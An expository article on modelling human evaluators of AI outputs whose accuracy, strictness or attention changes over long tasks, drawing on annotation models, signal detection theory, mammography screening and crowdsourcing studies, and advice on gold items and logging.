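# Modelling human evaluators whose judgement changes during long oversight tasks

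## What evaluators do, and what fixed-reliability models assume

Human evaluators are people who label, rate, compare or approve the outputs of AI systems. Developers use their judgements to train models and measure their quality, and organisations that deploy AI rely on evaluators to catch bad outputs before they do harm. Much of this work is long. One person may judge hundreds of answers in a shift and return to the same task for weeks. Over that time they may improve, tire, grow stricter or more lenient, or let the items they have just seen influence how they judge the next one.

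Most statistical models of evaluators leave out changes in judgement during a task. A static reliability model gives each evaluator a single accuracy or bias for the whole task. The alternative is to treat current skill or strictness as a latent state, an unobserved quantity that may change and that a model infers from behaviour. Education researchers have long done this with students in knowledge tracing, which estimates a learner's changing skill from their sequence of right and wrong answers. Whether evaluators need the same treatment depends on how much their judgement changes, and for some it may hardly change at all.

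### Rating, comparing and approving

An item is whatever the evaluator judges at one time: an answer, a pair of answers, an essay, an agent's action. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on training models with human judgements, describes the common formats. An evaluator may score a single answer from 1 to 5 or give it a thumbs up or down. More often, the evaluator sees two answers to the same prompt and marks which is better and by how much, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale with no tie. Developers then usually discard how much better the answer was and record only which one was chosen and which was rejected. Companies that buy such data typically receive it in weekly batches over about six weeks, and they expect to discard more of the early batches than the later ones. This suggests that early and late judgements differ in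 quality, though the evaluators' own learning need not be the reason, since buyers also refine their instructions in the first weeks.

Approval happens during deployment. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a 2026 framework for human oversight, operators monitor single outputs and domain experts review borderline cases. Each decision is a yes or no, based on a standard the evaluator keeps in mind.

Comparisons feed the reward model, a network that assigns a single number r to an answer. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, derives its training rule from the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of choice:

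P(evaluator prefers A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). If the model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen answer one point below, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is larger. The formula has no term for who made a choice or when, so training does not discount the mistakes an evaluator makes at the end of a shift. A further stage of training then tunes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

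Lambert also points out in *Lecture 8* that preferences themselves drift during and after labelling. This differs from a change in accuracy, which presupposes a right answer. *Cognitive Science*, the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), explicitly assumes that outputs have a quality that somebody could in theory know, even where the evaluator cannot see it immediately. Models of reliability need the same assumption. When evaluators judge which of two poems is better, "accuracy" can mean little more than agreement with other people.

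Scalable oversight methods help people supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes these as systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". Many of the proposed methods keep a human judge but change what that person judges. In debate, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, AI agents argue for and against a claim and the person assesses the arguments.

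### Estimating reliability without an answer key

An evaluator's accuracy is easy to measure on gold items, which have known answers, but most items don't have one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed this problem for patient records, which contain errors and may have no true response available for comparison. Their solution is still the standard static model.

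The model gives each evaluator a confusion matrix, a table with a column for every true label and a row for every label the evaluator might give. The cell A(k′, k) holds the probability that the evaluator answers k′ when the truth is k. A perfect evaluator has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while someone who passes nearly everything has a high diagonal entry for good outputs and a low one for flawed outputs. The model also includes d(k), the share of items whose true label is k, and makes the strong assumption that evaluators err independently of one another once the true label is fixed.

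With the tables in hand, Bayes' rule would give the probable true labels. With the true labels in hand, simple counting would give the tables. Since neither is available, the method alternates between the two, and Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, set out the steps. It can start from the majority vote on each item and the tables which that vote implies. The E-step (for expectation) then computes the probability of each true label for each item. Suppose a fifth of all answers are flawed. Ana marks 80% of flawed answers as flawed, and 10% of sound ones. Ben marks 60% and 30%. If Ana marks an answer flawed and Ben marks it sound, the two products are

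flawed: 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.064
sound: 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.056

and the probability that the answer is flawed is 0.064/0.120, or 0.53. The M-step (for maximisation) recounts every table with these probabilities as fractions. This answer enters Ana's table as 0.53 of a flawed answer that she caught and 0.47 of a sound answer that she wrongly marked. The shares d(k) get the same recount, and the two steps repeat until the numbers settle. They may settle on a solution that is only locally the best, so the starting guess matters.

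This procedure ignores the order of the items, so shuffling an evaluator's thousand judgements would not change the resulting table. The consequence is easier to see in the simplest version of the model, the one-coin version, which replaces each evaluator's table with a single probability p of being right. For a two-way choice with both labels equally common, Bayes' rule amounts to a weighted vote in which each person's vote has weight log(p/(1 − p)).

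Suppose an evaluator is 90% accurate in the first half of a task and 60% accurate in the second. A static model fits 75% and gives every vote a weight of log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. The correct weights are 2.20 and 0.41, so the static weight is too low in the first half and too high in the second. If the evaluator's colleagues are 70% accurate throughout, each has a weight of 0.85. In the first half, the evaluator should outvote two colleagues together (2.20 against 1.69), but loses with the static weight. In the second half, a single colleague should outvote the evaluator (0.85 against 0.41), but the evaluator wins with the static weight.

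The decline also breaks the independence assumption. If two evaluators decline in this way while judging the same items in the same order, both are wrong on 8.5% of items, whereas two independent evaluators with a steady 75% accuracy would both be wrong on 6.25%. When there are only two possible labels, evaluators who are both wrong also agree, so a static fit will count some of their shared mistakes as correct labels. Time-varying versions of the model let p, or the whole table, change over time.

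### Difficulty and severity on one scale

Dawid and Skene's tables ignore the item too: within one true class, a glaring flaw and a subtle one have the same chance of slipping past. The Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, supplies the missing piece. As Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, summarise it, the chance of a correct response rests on the person's ability minus the item's difficulty:

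log-odds(correct) = ability − difficulty

The model places an evaluator's ability and an item's difficulty on the same scale. An evaluator whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty is right 73% of the time, and one whose ability equals the difficulty is right 50% of the time. Fitting the model requires knowing which responses were correct, so for evaluators it applies directly only to gold items.

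Ratings and approvals call for a variant of the same subtraction, in which severity takes the place of ability. Severity is how strict an evaluator is, apart from how well they tell good from bad:

log-odds(approval) = quality of the output − difficulty of the task − severity of the evaluator

If an output has quality 2 and its task has difficulty 1, an evaluator with severity 0 approves it 73% of the time, and one with severity 1.5 approves it 38% of the time. A stricter evaluator has the same effect as a harder task, so severity and difficulty belong on one scale and take some care to tell apart. As with reward scores, only differences matter, so adding the same constant to every quality and every severity changes no prediction. A fair comparison of two evaluators therefore needs link items, which both have judged. The static form holds each evaluator's severity constant from the first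 item to the last. It also gives everyone the same slope, so it can't describe a careless evaluator whose approvals barely depend on quality well.

### Stricter without being better

Percent correct mixes severity with the ability to discriminate, and signal detection theory, a framework from the study of perception, separates them. It pictures an evaluator who forms an impression of each output's quality and approves the output if the impression clears a threshold. Let H be the share of good outputs that the evaluator approves and F the share of bad outputs that the evaluator approves. The function z converts a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the two quantities:

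d' = z(H) − z(F)
c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

Sensitivity, d', is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average impressions that good and bad outputs make. The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between those averages. It is positive for a strict evaluator and negative for a lenient one.

*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives an example of two people taking a face-memory test. Both have a d' of 2.0, but one scores 84% correct and the other 74%. The same figures can describe one evaluator at different times. In the table below, the lenient and neutral rows use Wixted's rates, and the strict row is the mirror image of the lenient one.

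| Evaluator is | Good outputs approved (H) | Bad outputs approved (F) | d' | c | Correct if half the outputs are good | Correct if 90% are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lenient | 98% | 50% | 2.0 | −1.0 | 74% | 93% |
| neutral | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 | 84% | 84% |
| strict | 50% | 2% | 2.0 | +1.0 | 74% | 55% |

An evaluator who moves from the first row to the second has become stricter but no better at telling good outputs from bad. Their accuracy still rises by ten points on a balanced set of gold items, which could be mistaken for learning. If nine outputs in ten are good, the same shift lowers their accuracy by nine points and could be mistaken for fatigue.

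The same confusion has occurred in industry. Quality-control inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov, citing a 1982 review, attribute this in most cases to a change in response bias. The distinction matters because a remedy that works on bias would fail if sensitivity had declined instead. However, the sensitivity measure d' is independent of strictness only if the impressions of good and bad outputs are both normally distributed with equal spread. Researchers can test this assumption with graded ratings, but not with yes-or-no data.

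Pairwise comparison avoids the threshold because the evaluator picks whichever answer seems better. Under the same assumptions, a d' of 2.0 corresponds to choosing the good output in 92% of good-bad pairs, however severe the evaluator is. Comparison data therefore cannot show a change in severity, although an evaluator may still develop other biases, such as favouring whichever answer appears first.

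### Four kinds of change and their traces

Learning is a lasting gain in the ability to tell good outputs from bad ones, through practice or feedback. With learning, d' rises with the number of items judged and stays at its new level after a weekend off. Fatigue is a temporary loss of accuracy or care that builds up with time on task and fades with rest, so d' falls during a session and recovers by the start of the next. If an evaluator learns and tires at the same rate, the two effects cancel and d' stays flat through the first session. Only the first items after a break then show how much the evaluator has learned.

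Drift is any change over time in an evaluator's severity or accuracy, whatever its cause. When only severity drifts, the criterion c changes while the sensitivity d' stays the same, so the evaluator approves either fewer or more outputs, both good and bad. Rest may not reverse this change.

Anchoring is the pull of a number, suggestion or earlier item on the present judgement. It depends on what the evaluator has just seen, not on how long they have been working, so a plot of accuracy against time is a poor way to detect it. It appears as a correlation between a judgement and whatever the evaluator saw just beforehand, after accounting for the item's quality. If the items come in random order, the upward and downward pulls largely cancel over a long block, and the only sign in that block's d' and c may be a slightly lower d'.

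All of these traces presuppose that the items themselves stay alike. A batch of harder items also lowers d'.

### When one number per evaluator is enough

A model that lets an evaluator's accuracy change needs more data than one that holds it fixed. Suppose the person in the earlier example, who falls from 90% to 60%, judges ten gold items in each half. The standard error of the difference is about 18 points, so even this 30-point fall is less than two standard errors from zero. A fall from 80% to 75% would need about 560 gold items in each half to reach two standard errors. Small samples also cause problems for the signal detection measures. An evaluator who approves all 25 good outputs has an H of 1, for which z is infinite. The usual correction counts this as 24.5 out of 25, so the resulting d' depends partly on the correction.

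Paun and colleagues compared six models on four datasets, and none of the models lets evaluators change over time. On a word-meaning task with 177 items and 34 evaluators, the more complex models recovered the true labels no better than the simple ones. The Dawid-Skene model, which has a separate table for each person, predicted held-out judgements worse than a model that gave everybody the same table. Models with partial pooling, which estimate individuals but draw each estimate towards the group average, predicted best. Separate tables did help on Phrase Detectives, an online language game with 43,161 judgements on 5,892 items, where the Dawid-Skene model got 94% of labels right against 88% for majority vote. Giving each person a separate table for each half of the task would double the number of evaluator parameters to estimate from the same judgements, so such a model should overfit sooner.

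How work is spread among evaluators matters as much as the total. In Phrase Detectives, the median player judged 13 items and the busiest judged 3,395. Thirteen judgements are too few to show a trend, and about the most anyone could estimate from them is a single accuracy, pulled towards the average. The busiest player made enough judgements to test whether their accuracy changed.

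## Which changes to expect: evidence on practice and time on task

Psychologists have long expected people to get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch for them. In the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on shift. Norman Mackworth then asked RAF observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report each time it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance also dropped after half an hour. Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement. An evaluator who approves an AI agent's actions, nearly all of them harmless, seems to have much the same job.

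Most of the evidence, however, comes from laboratories. In *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer*, Taylor Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues found 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database, but only four that tested for it in people doing their real jobs. Their own study of English breast screening is a fifth, and its mammogram readers did not show the expected decline.

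### Two hundred mammograms without a break

The study covers 360 qualified readers and the mammograms of 1,069,566 women. Two readers examine each woman's images and decide whether to recall her for further tests. Software recorded the time of every decision, so the researchers could count how many cases a reader had examined since the last break, which they defined as 20 minutes or more without a decision. They also knew which women had cancer. Screening detected it in 8,761 women, and another 2,046 developed symptomatic cancer within three years. Almost every item therefore served as a gold item, although some of the later cancers may have grown after the screening.

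Readers recalled 4.66% of women at the start of a session, 3.69% at the hundredth case and 3.24% at the two-hundredth. Their average time per case fell from 73.7 seconds to 60.6 and then 55.1. About half of the change in speed came within the first 20 cases, and about half of the change in recall came within the first 40, so a straight line would fit both badly. The share of cancers that readers detected did not change significantly.

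Rest partly reversed the change. Readers began by recalling about 5% of women after at least eight hours away, and about 4.7% after breaks of 20 minutes or more.

For half of the batches, the two readers read the cases in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer women and worked faster as they went on, so the order of the cases doesn't explain the pattern. The same trends appeared when the researchers compared only sessions of similar length, which rules out the explanation that quick, lenient readers work longer.

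Taylor Phillips and colleagues explain the result as a shift in criterion. They use a model of visual search in which people looking for rare targets demand stronger evidence before reporting one and give up each search sooner, while their ability to discriminate, d', stays the same. A recall corresponds to rejecting an AI output, so the equivalent change in an AI evaluator would be greater leniency.

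A shift to a stricter criterion should usually reduce detections. Between the first 30 cases of a working day and cases 91 to 200, the false alarm rate fell from 4.7% to 3.5%, a shift of 0.14 on the z scale of signal detection theory. If a reader begins by catching 80% of cancers and d' stays constant, the same shift lowers the detection rate to 76%. The researchers raise the possibility that readers start out recalling so many borderline cases that the ones they later let go almost never involve cancer, in which case the loss could be smaller.

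The English data cannot exclude a loss of this size. The estimated odds ratio for detecting a cancer is 0.998 for every five further cases (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Compounded over 200 cases, this is about 8% fewer cancers detected (interval 21% fewer to 3% more).

### A small loss in Norway

*Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 Norwegian radiologists and found that the rate of detected cancers fell by 10% between the tenth and the two-hundredth case in a batch, from 4.0 to 3.6 per thousand readings. False positives fell by more than a quarter, from 5.4% to 3.9%. Median reading time also fell, from 35 seconds at the tenth case to 23 at the hundred-and-fiftieth, and the researchers attribute 17% of the effect on detected cancers to the shorter reading time.

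The English finding of no change and the Norwegian finding of a small loss are therefore closer than they sound. In both countries, readers became faster and less willing to recall, and the Norwegian loss lies well inside the interval for the English estimate.

The Norwegian estimate also has weaknesses. Backmann and colleagues counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist caught it, so their estimate leaves out cancers that both missed. Staff also seem to have flagged some suspicious cases in advance, which radiologists then read first. The first three cases in a batch contained nearly twice as many detected cancers as those after the sixty-sixth. The researchers excluded those first three cases from their models, but if some flagged cases came slightly later, part of the apparent decline reflects which cancers were left to find.

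The English data came from a randomised trial, *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (2016). Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues reasoned that if readers miss more cancers towards the end of a batch, a second reader who starts from the other end should catch some of them. The detection rate was nearly the same, at 0.88% with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order. But the median batch had only 35 cases, and in 30 of the 46 centres the second reader could see the first reader's decision. The trial is good evidence against a large decline within short batches, but provides little evidence about performance after 200 cases.

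Studies of whole working days have more mixed results. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop with 197 radiologists in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning, the opposite of the English trend. It also cites an analysis of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, whose drafts matched their supervisors' final versions less closely as the day went on, with a partial recovery around midday. Fatigue should produce this pattern, although a heavily edited report need not contain a wrong diagnosis.

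### Crowd workers and exam raters over weeks

Unlike mammography readers, most people who label data for AI are not highly trained. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) followed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, as they described images, wrote questions about them and checked other workers' questions and answers. Checking is the closest of these tasks to evaluation. The 177 checkers who completed at least 100 rounds of 50 judgements agreed with the majority 88.1% of the time at the start and 89.0% at the end. Long-term describers' accuracy went from 97.9% to 96.6%, and question writers' from 88.4% to 87.5%. Individuals' scores changed by about three percentage points on average, up or down, and some of that is sampling error. Checkers also became about 25% faster.

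The researchers then tested whether workers were doing only enough to get paid. They assigned 1,134 people to a checking task that rejected work below either 96% or 70% accuracy on hidden gold items, and told only some of them their score and the threshold. Average accuracy stayed between 93% and 95% in all four conditions, but the conditions did affect who kept working. Of the 267 people who faced the high threshold and could see their score, 200 stopped once they fell below it.

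This self-selection limits what we can conclude from the stability, because workers who tire or struggle can leave, and the long-term analysis includes only those who completed at least 100 rounds. The analysis also measures time as a percentage of each person's total work, which mixes the beginnings and ends of many sittings. Workers who got worse during each sitting but recovered before the next would therefore appear stable.

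Even these workers changed a little at the start. Hata and colleagues predicted each question writer's accuracy over the last tenth of their work. Using the writer's own average over the first five tasks gave an error of 3.4 points, compared with 6.9 for assuming that every writer had average accuracy. With 200 tasks to learn from, the writer's own average still missed by 3.0 points, while a curve that allowed for early improvement followed by a plateau missed by 1.4. The curve was less accurate than the writer's own average when data were scarce.

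Exam scoring offers a stricter test because raters' scores can be checked against experts' scores. Palermo (2022), in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, studied 1,329 people who scored American students' short written answers from 0 to 2. The raters gave 644,670 scores to answers that experts had already scored, which were hidden among their ordinary work. Their scores differed from the experts' by 0.16 points on average. The estimated daily change in this error and both ends of its credible interval are zero to three decimal places, so the average could have changed by little more than 0.01 points over 25 days.

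Individual raters did vary from day to day. Giving each rater a separate time trend improved the model's fit by about 2,000 points on a measure where Palermo regards a difference of five as substantial. An average trend near zero can therefore hide raters who improve and raters who get worse. The error measure also ignores direction, so a rater who moved from half a point too generous to half a point too strict would appear unchanged. Supervisors also checked these raters' scores and gave them feedback, which may partly explain their stability.

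### Two datasets with signs of change

Records from a Chinese commercial platform show wider swings. In *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) released six million labels that 2,413 workers produced over about six months. A worker's accuracy on a single set of tasks sometimes differed from that worker's overall accuracy by more than 50 points. For two workers with more than 50,000 labels each, the correlation between accuracy on one task set and accuracy on the next few was above 0.3, so their good and bad spells tended to persist.

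A slowly changing latent state would produce persistent spells, but so would other causes. Workers compare gestures in some task sets and faces or expressions in others. If the platform releases several hard sets in a row, accuracy stays low even if the worker hasn't changed. When a worker labels only a few items in a set, their accuracy can also differ from their average by 50 points through luck. Wang and colleagues chose the two workers to illustrate the pattern, so we can't tell from them how common it is.

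*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest decline over a whole project. Three students who were native Setswana speakers labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in a training round and seven batches. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. Meanwhile, the average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9. The researchers interpret this as a sign of "autopilot" labelling, clearest in two of the three students.

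The run lengths are weaker evidence than they appear. If someone assigns labels in random order, the average run is about 1/(1 − s), where s is the sum of the squared label shares. The final dataset is 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, so s is 0.38 and the expected run is 1.6. The late runs are only slightly longer than this. A student who came to label 60% of tweets "neutral", and correspondingly fewer "negative", would produce runs of about 1.8 even while considering every tweet carefully. The student would only have moved the line between neutral and negative, the distinction the three students disagreed on most.

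Speed does not explain the decline either. Most of the students' speed-up came between the first and second batches, while agreement fell most sharply between the fourth and fifth. The best predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last labels on a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated their labels. The long gaps came mostly in later batches, when coursework was increasing, so the effects of time gap, workload and practice are hard to separate. Students who worked at the same time may also have sat together and occasionally conferred. The three students' labels diverged, but without gold items the data cannot show who became less accurate.

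### How many large falls does chance produce?

CIFAR-10H is a set of human labels for small photographs, each showing one of ten kinds of object. It records the order in which each of 2,571 crowd workers labelled 200 images, with ten attention checks mixed in. Mou and colleagues compared each person's accuracy on the first and second hundred images and found 18 people whose accuracy fell by more than ten points. Nine of the 18 had passed the attention checks. The researchers then used three of the 18 accuracy curves to simulate experts for a system that routes cases between a person and a model.

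With so many annotators, some falls will occur by luck. Average accuracy is 94.9%. If everybody had exactly that accuracy throughout, the difference between two halves of 100 images would have a standard deviation of

√(2 × 0.949 × 0.051 / 100) = 0.031, or 3.1 points.

A fall of more than ten points means at least 11 more errors in the second half. The exact binomial probability of such a fall is 0.046%, so we would expect about 1.2 of them by chance among 2,571 people.

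This is too low, because annotators differ and less accurate people have noisier scores. The following mix is invented, but it has the right average:

| Share of annotators | Constant accuracy | Probability of a fall of more than 10 points | Expected number of falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 97% | 0.002% | 0.04 |
| 20% | 92% | 0.33% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 86% | 1.6% | 4.2 |

Chance now produces about six falls, nearly all among the less accurate annotators. Most of these annotators would still pass the attention checks, so the right comparison is with the nine who passed. Nine is far above 1.2, but if chance produces six falls on average, it will produce nine or more about one time in seven. The count alone does not show that these nine people changed. Anyone with the raw data could settle this by using each annotator's own accuracy, or by counting rises of more than ten points, since chance produces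 as many rises as falls.

The shapes of the individual curves are better evidence. One annotator, who passed nine of the ten checks, dropped to about 15% accuracy over some 20 images just after the halfway point and then recovered. A person with a steady accuracy near 95% would essentially never get 17 out of 20 wrong, so this lapse was real. The attention checks could easily have missed it, since 20 images contain only one check on average.

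Large falls were rare, whether or not they were real. Only 18 of the 2,571 annotators (0.7%) had one, and several of those 18 were close to guessing for most of the session. A general decline of a point or two would hardly change this count, but it would be obvious in the average change across all annotators, which has a standard error of less than a tenth of a point.

### Learning to recognise AI text

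The studies so far give little sign of learning beyond the first few tasks, but most of their evaluators rarely found out whether a particular judgement was right. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) varied this feedback in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*. They showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and asked which was human. Half the participants learned the answer after each of 20 pairs, and half saw their results only at the end.

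Participants with feedback were right 65.1% of the time and those without it 55.4%. With feedback, the log-odds of a correct answer rose by 0.053 per pair, which would take someone who averages 65% from about 53% on the first pair to about 75% on the twentieth. Participants without feedback showed no significant trend. They were also wrong most often at the highest level of confidence, where they did worse than chance. Some consistently chose the wrong text, probably because they had a mistaken idea of how AI writes and nothing corrected it.

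Feedback does not always lead to improvement. In an earlier experiment, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Real or Fake Text?*, asked students to find the point where a passage switched from human writing to the output of a language model, mostly versions of GPT-2. Everyone saw the answer after each round. One group received course credit for taking part and did not improve, with a correlation of −0.06 between rounds played and score. The other group received a detailed guide to the errors such models make, and credit in proportion to their points. Their correlation was 0.42, but because they had both the guide and the incentive, it is unclear which of them mattered.

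Brief instruction without continuing feedback achieved little. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) describes three short trainings, with at most three example texts. The 1,170 evaluators trained this way then tried to identify text written by GPT-3. Dugan and colleagues report that accuracy after training reached only about 55%. Each evaluator judged just five texts, too few for practice to add anything.

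Detecting AI text is an unusual skill because each new generation of models lacks some of the clues that gave away the last. The people in these experiments learned to recognise particular models, and an evaluator who has become good at spotting one model's faults may have to relearn the skill for the next.

The evidence is thinner for judgements of quality. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports on seven students who each compared 60 pairs of AI-written stories. Their pace stayed steady, and four of the seven said they had felt no fatigue, but neither fact is strong evidence about the quality of their judgements. Mammography readers and crowd workers sped up considerably with little or no loss of accuracy, so care could also decline while pace stays steady. The students agreed with one another barely more than they would have by chance, so there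 is no standard for measuring a decline.

### Pace, feedback and the rarity of faults

The most obvious difference between the old vigilance experiments and the mammography studies is who controls the timing. Mackworth's clock hand jumped once, and an observer who looked away missed it. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader decides. Taylor Phillips and colleagues describe an airport study that falls between the two. Baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour and choose their own breaks found as many simulated threats as colleagues limited to 20 minutes, but detection declined with time when bags arrived at a high rate. Someone comparing stored answers at their own speed should therefore speed up and lose little accuracy within a session. Someone who must approve an agent's actions before a timer runs out is closer to Mackworth's observers, so it is reasonable to expect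 a real drop in sensitivity within the first hour.

Learning depends on feedback and probably also on a reason to use it. An evaluator who gets both may gain 20 points over the first 20 items of an unfamiliar task. Without either, an evaluator will probably improve briefly while getting used to the instructions and then level off, perhaps while still making confident mistakes. Over weeks, the accuracy of people who stay typically changes by about three points in either direction, and few people's accuracy is likely to collapse.

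Evaluators are more likely to drift towards leniency when faults are rare. Backmann and colleagues suggest that reading many healthy cases in a row lowers a radiologist's expectation of finding cancer, an effect similar to anchoring. Likewise, an evaluator who has approved 200 harmless actions may demand more evidence before rejecting the next one. Where faults are common, evaluators don't see such long runs of harmless actions, so their criterion should be steadier.

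Percent correct can hide such a drift, as in the earlier comparison of lenient and strict evaluators. If 1% of outputs are faulty, the shift estimated for the English readers raises overall accuracy by just over one percentage point, but evaluators miss four more of every hundred faults.

Nobody in these studies judged AI-written code or an agent's actions. The slowest story reader typically spent seven minutes on a pair, and most of the other judgements took seconds. Reviewing a large code change can take an hour, so a reviewer may tire before reaching the first verdict. That fatigue would then appear in a sequence of verdicts only as lower accuracy on long items.

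## Collecting judgements so that change can be seen

The students who labelled Setswana tweets agreed less with each other over time, but without gold items nobody could tell whose accuracy had fallen. The long-term crowd workers looked stable, but the analysis pooled judgements from the beginnings and ends of many sittings, which could have hidden changes within a sitting. A better design could have avoided both problems. It has to be in place before the first judgement, because most of the information it provides cannot be recovered later.

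### What to record

Each verdict needs a record of the evaluator, the item, the time, the session, the version of the guidelines and the version of the AI model that produced the output. The versions matter because a rewritten instruction can make all the evaluators stricter at once, and a new model makes different mistakes, which the same evaluator may find harder to spot. If the guidelines and the model change at the same time, no analysis can separate their effects from each other or from a change in the evaluators. A team can avoid this by giving half of the evaluators the new guidelines a week later and by mixing some of the old model's outputs in with the new.

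Public datasets seldom record even the time. Wang and colleagues compare 22 crowdsourcing datasets, and only their own has a timestamp for every label.

Submission times alone are a rough guide to effort. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) measures time per text as the gap between consecutive submissions, and keeps only gaps of 1 to 20 minutes to exclude skipped texts and breaks. This also discards judgements made in under a minute, which may be careless, and counts a ten-minute break as slow work. Logging when an item opens, when the evaluator submits it and when they leave the screen avoids both problems.

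Rest reverses fatigue but not learning, so the gold items just before and just after a break are the most informative. But evaluators who choose when to stop may do so after a run of hard items, and their results would then improve after the break even if they weren't tired. Scheduling some breaks at random times removes this bias.

### A separate random order for each evaluator

When everyone judges the items in the same order, mistakes on a hard item near the end look like fatigue. If each evaluator has their own random order, every item comes early for some people and late for others, so difficulty no longer rises or falls with position. Random orders also spread tired evaluators' mistakes across different items, which reduces the shared errors that mislead a static reliability model.

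Hard items can end up last without anyone planning it, because evaluators skip them and the queue brings them back at the end, or because a manager saves disputed cases for the final day. The log should therefore include skips and the position at which each item first appeared. In a project that lasts weeks, new outputs keep arriving, so a team can randomise only within each batch and needs link items to compare batches.

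### How many gold items it takes

Gold items, whose correct answers are known, measure accuracy directly. When evaluators approve or reject outputs, the gold items should include both good and flawed ones, because an evaluator who becomes stricter gets more accurate on flawed outputs and less accurate on good ones.

Suppose an evaluator's accuracy falls from 85% to 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of gold items needed in each period is

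n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.85 − 0.75)² ≈ 247

or about 250. A fall half as large, from 85% to 80%, takes about 900. With only 50 gold items per period, the fall would have to reach about 61% for the same chance of detection.

If one item in ten is gold, an evaluator must make 2,500 judgements to cover 250 gold items. At two minutes each, that is 83 hours of work in each period, and the evaluator may well have changed again before finishing. Few evaluators will judge enough items for a test that uses only their own data.

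One solution is to pool evaluators. Twenty-five people who each judge ten gold items per period also provide 250 judgements, enough to detect a fall in the group's average accuracy. If the size of the fall varies between people with a standard deviation of ten points, the chance of detection drops to roughly 70%. Pooling also doesn't show who got worse. Another solution is to smooth over time. A model that assumes skill changes gradually can estimate Wednesday's accuracy partly from Tuesday's and Thursday's gold items. Most of the models in the following sections do one or both.

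Fatigue is easier to study in one person than a lasting change because it recurs across sessions. Ten gold items at the start and ten at the end of each of 25 sessions give 250 early judgements and 250 late ones to compare.

### Early or spread out

Jung and Lease (2015), in *Modeling Temporal Crowd Work Quality with Limited Supervision*, tested when to use a small supply of gold items. Their data came from 49 crowd workers, who each gave an average of 134 labels judging whether web pages were relevant to a search. Jung and Lease trained a model for each worker to predict whether that worker's next label would be correct. One method used all the gold items at the start. The other used ten at the start and spread the rest evenly over the remaining work.

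| Gold items per worker | All at the start | Ten at the start, the rest spread out |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 56.1% | 58.6% |
| 20 | 59.6% | 61.3% |
| 25 | 64.3% | 64.4% |
| 60 | 75.2% | 75.9% |

The percentages are the share of correct predictions. Spreading was significantly better with 15 and 20 gold items, but the difference had almost disappeared at 25. Increasing the number of early gold items from 15 to 20 added 3.5 points, so spreading the last five of 15 helped about as much as adding three or four gold items. Spreading helped most for workers whose accuracy fluctuated most.

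The advantage also shrank when the model learned from labels without gold answers. Jung and Lease trained on each such label as both correct and incorrect. They weighted the two possibilities by a cautious estimate of the worker's recent accuracy, and gave them less weight the further the label was from the last gold item. With this method and 15 gold items, placing the gold items early reached 61.3% and spreading them out reached 61.8%.

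The timing of gold items matters only modestly for prediction, but detecting change requires some late ones, because early items alone provide no later judgements for comparison.

### Choosing gold items

Preference data seldom have a clearly right answer. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that gold items should have near-certain answers and look like the other items. They select the pairs on which a reward model is most confident and suggest that experts then filter them. On most of the six preference datasets they examined, the reward model agreed with the human choice on more than 90% of its most confident tenth of pairs. They recommend a few tens of gold items, up to about a hundred. That is enough to identify careless evaluators but not to detect a ten-point fall in one person's accuracy.

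They also ran an experiment with 90 evaluators, comparing these gold items with questions that simply told people to choose a particular option. Evaluators who passed the realistic gold items were more accurate on the remaining items than those who failed, and this gap was larger than the one for the instructed questions.

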